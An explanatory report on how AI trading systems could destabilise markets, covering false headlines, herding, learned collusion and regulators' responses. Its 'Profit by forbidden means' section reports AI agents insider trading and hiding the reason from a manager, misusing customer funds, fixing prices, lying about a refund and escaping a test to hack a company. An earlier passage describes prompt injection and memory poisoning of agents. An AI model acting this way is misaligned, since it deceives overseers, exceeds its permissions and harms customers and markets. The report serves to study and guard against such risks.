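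Checking a headline before trading on it costs money. Suppose 90 percent of sudden headlines are true, and a program that trades at once gains 2 percent on each true one and loses 2 percent on each false one, for an average gain of 1.6 percent per headline. If the program spends a minute checking, it avoids every false headline but gains only 0.2 percent on the true ones, because the price has already moved, and its average gain falls to 0.18 percent. The firm therefore earns more by trading without checking, even though every firm that does so makes false headlines move prices more.

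Besides publishing false news that anyone could read, attackers can target the machines themselves. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, describes several ways to do this in a draft guide for financial firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). An attacker might hide instructions to the agent in text that looks like information, or slip false material into the notes the agent keeps between decisions, which could distort its trades much later. Firms can limit the damage by giving an agent as few permissions as possible and restricting what it can reach, but these measures don't help the agent judge whether an ordinary sentence about Brackwell is true.

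A human supervisor could have helped in both episodes, though only after the first trades. In 2013 the denial came five minutes after the tweet, so someone who paused a program immediately would have avoided selling near the bottom. In 2025 a CNBC anchor pointed out on air that the source of the claim was unclear. A pension fund can require a person to approve any trade based on a single unconfirmed report, since it loses little by waiting ten minutes, but a high-frequency trading firm that waited for approval couldn't compete on speed.

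### Many models, one conclusion

False news can move a whole market because many traders react to it in the same direction. A true document could have the same effect if trading systems used similar language models that all misread it in the same way.

Suppose 100 funds each decide whether to buy or sell 1,000 Brackwell shares. If they decide independently, most of the buying and selling cancels out. The typical gap between the two is

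1,000 × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of funds and *r* is the correlation between any two funds' decisions, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

| Correlation between funds | Typical gap between buying and selling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 shares |
| 0.1 | 33,000 shares |
| 0.5 | 71,000 shares |
| 1 | 100,000 shares |

If other investors will buy 20,000 shares within a dollar of the current price, the market can absorb the typical gap when the funds are independent. A correlation of only 0.1 between the funds makes the gap too large to absorb. Market makers who notice the one-sided selling will then lower their bids or withdraw, leaving less liquidity when more is needed.

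Agreement does no harm when the models are right. If 100 funds all understand the note on page 87, the price should fall to $36, and the sooner the better. But the funds could all make the same mistake, or they could all sell at once and push the price to $30 before anyone is ready to buy.

Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve tested a narrower kind of herding in 2025, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. They repeated an experiment that economists had run with financial professionals, using language models in place of the professionals.

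A simplified version shows the reasoning behind such experiments. Brackwell is equally likely to be worth $41 or $36, and each trader gets a private tip that is right 70 percent of the time. Two traders have bought, which suggests that both had favorable tips. A third trader has an unfavorable tip, which cancels one of the favorable ones, so she puts the chance of $41 at 70 percent and values the share at $39.50. If the price is still $38.50, she should ignore her tip and buy. The next trader would learn nothing from her purchase and would face the same choice, so everyone could keep buying because of two early tips that might be wrong. Economists call this an information cascade.

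In a market, though, buying raises the price. After two purchases it should be about $40.22, more than the $39.50 she thinks the share is worth, so she should trust her tip and sell. Copying the others would be a mistake here, but it can be rational in more complicated versions of this example, where traders are unsure how much the others know.

The models herded less often than people. They followed their own tips 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals, according to the summary in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Cascades appeared in 0 to 9 percent of the models' decisions and roughly 20 percent of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee also found that explicitly telling the models to maximise profit, as a trading firm probably would, could make them herd.

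This result is reassuring about copying, but the experiment gave each trader a separate tip, so it barely addresses the larger worry that models will make the same mistake independently. A hundred copies of one model reading Brackwell's filing might all misunderstand it in the same way and place matching orders, even if they ignored each other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that no experiment has tested whether models herd more when markets are under stress, which is when herding would matter most. Simulations can imitate a crisis, but *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies coordination failures among such agents, warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

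*Machine Spirits* (2026) put different language models into simulated asset markets and found that their behaviour varied widely, which suggests that a market with several models would be safer than a market with one. Even copies of the same model can behave differently, as they did in Wang's repeated runs. How much this helps depends on how many companies supply the models. If three developers split the funds equally, an error in one developer's model could still affect a third of the funds at once.

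Staff at a single fund can see that their own order for 1,000 shares is small, sensibly priced and based on a reasonable argument, but they can't see that 80 other funds have the same order for the same reason. They would notice the price falling and could stop selling within a minute or two, fast enough to protect a fund that trades slowly. But if everyone stops at once, liquidity may disappear, as it did in the Flash Crash, and the market then depends on its circuit breakers.

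### Programs that learn not to compete

When many similar models trade, the harm comes from too much trading in the same direction. Programs can also learn to trade too little, which makes prices less accurate and increases the programs' profits.

Suppose two programs both discover that a share trading at $36 is worth $42. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and each program pays the final price for all its shares.

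| What they buy | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 shares each | $40 | $4,000 each |
| 1,500 shares each | $39 | $4,500 each |
| One buys 2,250, the other 1,500 | $39.75 | $5,062.50 and $3,375 |

Both programs make more money if each buys 1,500 shares instead of 2,000. The price then stops at $39 instead of $40, further from the true value, and the investors who sold to them receive less. But each program could gain another $562.50 by buying 2,250 shares while the other buys 1,500. If both keep changing their orders to increase their own profit, they end up back at 2,000 shares each, where neither can gain by changing its order alone. Competition normally protects everyone else in this way.

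Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a richer version of this market with programs that learn by trial and error. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, but they still earned more than competitive traders would.

The programs use a method called Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable every possible order would be in every situation, and after each round it updates the entry for the order it has just tried:

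new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives later profits. The program tries many orders at random early on, then increasingly picks the order with the highest estimate as it learns.

The threat of punishment can raise trading programs' profits by deterring each from buying too much. A program that remembers recent prices may learn that a price of $39.75 means its rival bought too much, and respond by buying 2,000 shares in the next few rounds. The rival gains $562.50 once and then loses $500 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to make buying too much unprofitable. Neither program needs to understand what it is doing, only to have found that large orders lead to poor profits later. This works only if the price reveals when a rival has bought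 too much, which it can't do if other investors' orders move it by a dollar or two at random.

The other route to collusion is a flaw in how the programs learn. Suppose other investors happen to buy 4,000 shares in the same round. If both programs bought 2,000, the price rises to $44 and each loses $4,000. If both bought 1,500, it rises to $43 and each loses only $1,500. The same bad luck therefore gives the larger order a much lower score. The program then rarely tries that order again, so the low score may never be corrected. A score that is too high does get corrected, because the program keeps placing that order until good and bad luck average out. So all the programs drift towards cautious orders, and each profits from the others' caution. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) name both mechanisms in an earlier abstract and call this one "collusion through biased learning".

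It is uncertain how much of this would happen in a real market. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as an infinitely repeated trading game and the results as what the programs do once their learning has stabilised. Real programs face new rivals and conditions before their learning can stabilise, and their owners retrain them. An outsider can also break up the arrangement. In the example, a third program with the correct share value of $42 could buy another 1,500 shares and make $2,250, which would halve the other two programs' profits. The flaw in the learning seems more likely than the punishments to occur in real markets, because it doesn't require the programs to monitor each other. If several firms train similar programs in similar ways, all of those programs could develop it.

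Unlike language models, these programs learn from prices and profits and don't use text. A language model might behave differently in the same market. There seems to be no published evidence yet that learning programs have colluded in this way on a real stock exchange.

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word "collusion". He points out that it means a secret agreement, while the researchers rule out any "agreement, communication, or intent". He has a point, and it matters in court because competition law usually requires an agreement. But the investors who sell at $39 instead of $40 lose the same dollar whether or not it is called collusion, so a gap in the law would make the problem harder to fix.

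The programs may hold back for months, which would give a supervisor plenty of time to act but almost nothing to notice. No order is too large, the profits are steady and the risk is low, which usually earns a trading desk praise. Detecting the pattern would take records from several firms over a long period. This has happened with human traders. In 1994 two academics, William Christie and Paul Schultz, rather than the dealers' supervisors, discovered from quotation records that Nasdaq dealers avoided prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar in many heavily traded shares, which kept spreads wide.

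### Profit by forbidden means

In 2023 Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm. GPT-4 traded on an inside tip about a merger, although it had been told that this was forbidden, and then usually hid the reason for the trade from its manager.

Later tests gave newer models other incentives to misbehave. *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a 2024 paper by Claudia Biancotti and colleagues, had models play the head of a financial firm and decide whether to use customers' money to pay the firm's debts. How often they did so varied widely between models. In a 2026 simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine business with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It coordinated prices with rival agents and falsely told a customer that it had paid a refund. Andon Labs noted that the model sometimes seemed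 to recognise that it was in a simulation, so it might have been more honest with real customers. Such instructions also encourage misconduct, and a trading firm could give better ones.

Agents have broken rules outside simulations too. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* lists the incident among the reasons for policymakers' concern. The test was of computer security, not trading, but a trading agent also has a goal, access to other systems and rules that prevent it from getting a better result.

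Suppose a bank's trading agent can search the bank's internal files and, three weeks before Brackwell's filing, finds a message from Brackwell's customer about the contract. It sells Brackwell shares and gives "slowing demand for industrial pumps" as its reason. The order passes every pre-trade control. A supervisor who reads the explanation will probably approve the order, because the explanation is reasonable and might even be true. In Liu and colleagues' test, language models often gave unreliable explanations of their trades, even without any motive to deceive.

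To catch this, the bank would need a record of which files the agent opened before it traded. The FSB's draft recommends such records, with particular attention to agents that look at more data than a task requires. It also advises firms to investigate supervisors who approve everything an agent proposes. The records would help the bank reconstruct the trade afterwards, but a supervisor is unlikely to read them in time to stop it, because an agent may take hundreds of steps before placing one order.

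Prevention is more reliable. Banks already keep lists of companies they hold inside information about, and bar their staff from trading those companies' shares. Software can block an agent from making the same trades and from opening confidential files. Neither measure requires anyone to judge the agent's motives. They fail only if nobody at the bank realises that the message about Brackwell is inside information, which is a long-standing problem with human traders too.

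### How international bodies see the risks

Regulators take these risks seriously but think most of them have not yet materialized. In their published statements, they differ more in what they emphasize and ask firms to do than in which risks they name.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives the benefits the most prominence. In an October 2024 article that CNBC Africa republished, its staff expected AI to improve risk management and deepen liquidity, but also to make markets more opaque, harder to monitor and easier to manipulate. *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026), a chapter of the IMF's April stability report, discusses AI as an investment boom that had helped to lift share prices. The boom poses a different risk, since shares in AI companies could fall sharply even if no machine traded them.

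The Bank of England has moved furthest towards testing these risks. Its financial policy committee concluded that risks from AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more advanced systems, according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that when a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, the Bank replied that it was running scenarios and simulations focused on herding. Deputy governor for financial stability Sarah Breeden has since warned that AI "could amplify volatility" and that the rules may need to change, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

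In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published tools to help regulators supervise AI systems, from older machine learning to agents. The tools are non-binding and non-prescriptive (Regulation Tomorrow, *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets*, 2026), so their effect will depend on which national regulators use them.

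The FSB covers the widest range of these risks. In its June draft, it warned that firms relying on common models and data could behave alike and worsen a crisis, that attackers could manipulate agents, and that agents could take illegal actions without human approval. It also said that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as their use grows. In the final version, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB still calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses. It dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and instead reminds them that agents "do not reason like humans", according to CNA. Like IOSCO's tools, the guidance is not binding.

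The FSB tries to resolve the tension by asking firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. For example, a fund could let its agent make small trades alone but require a person to approve any order above $50,000 or any trade in a company that has been in the news for less than an hour. That person could then study a few decisions instead of monitoring thousands. This suits an agent that trades a few times a day, but not a program that relies on trading in the first second after a headline. The firm that owns such a program has to decide in advance how much to let it lose on a false headline.
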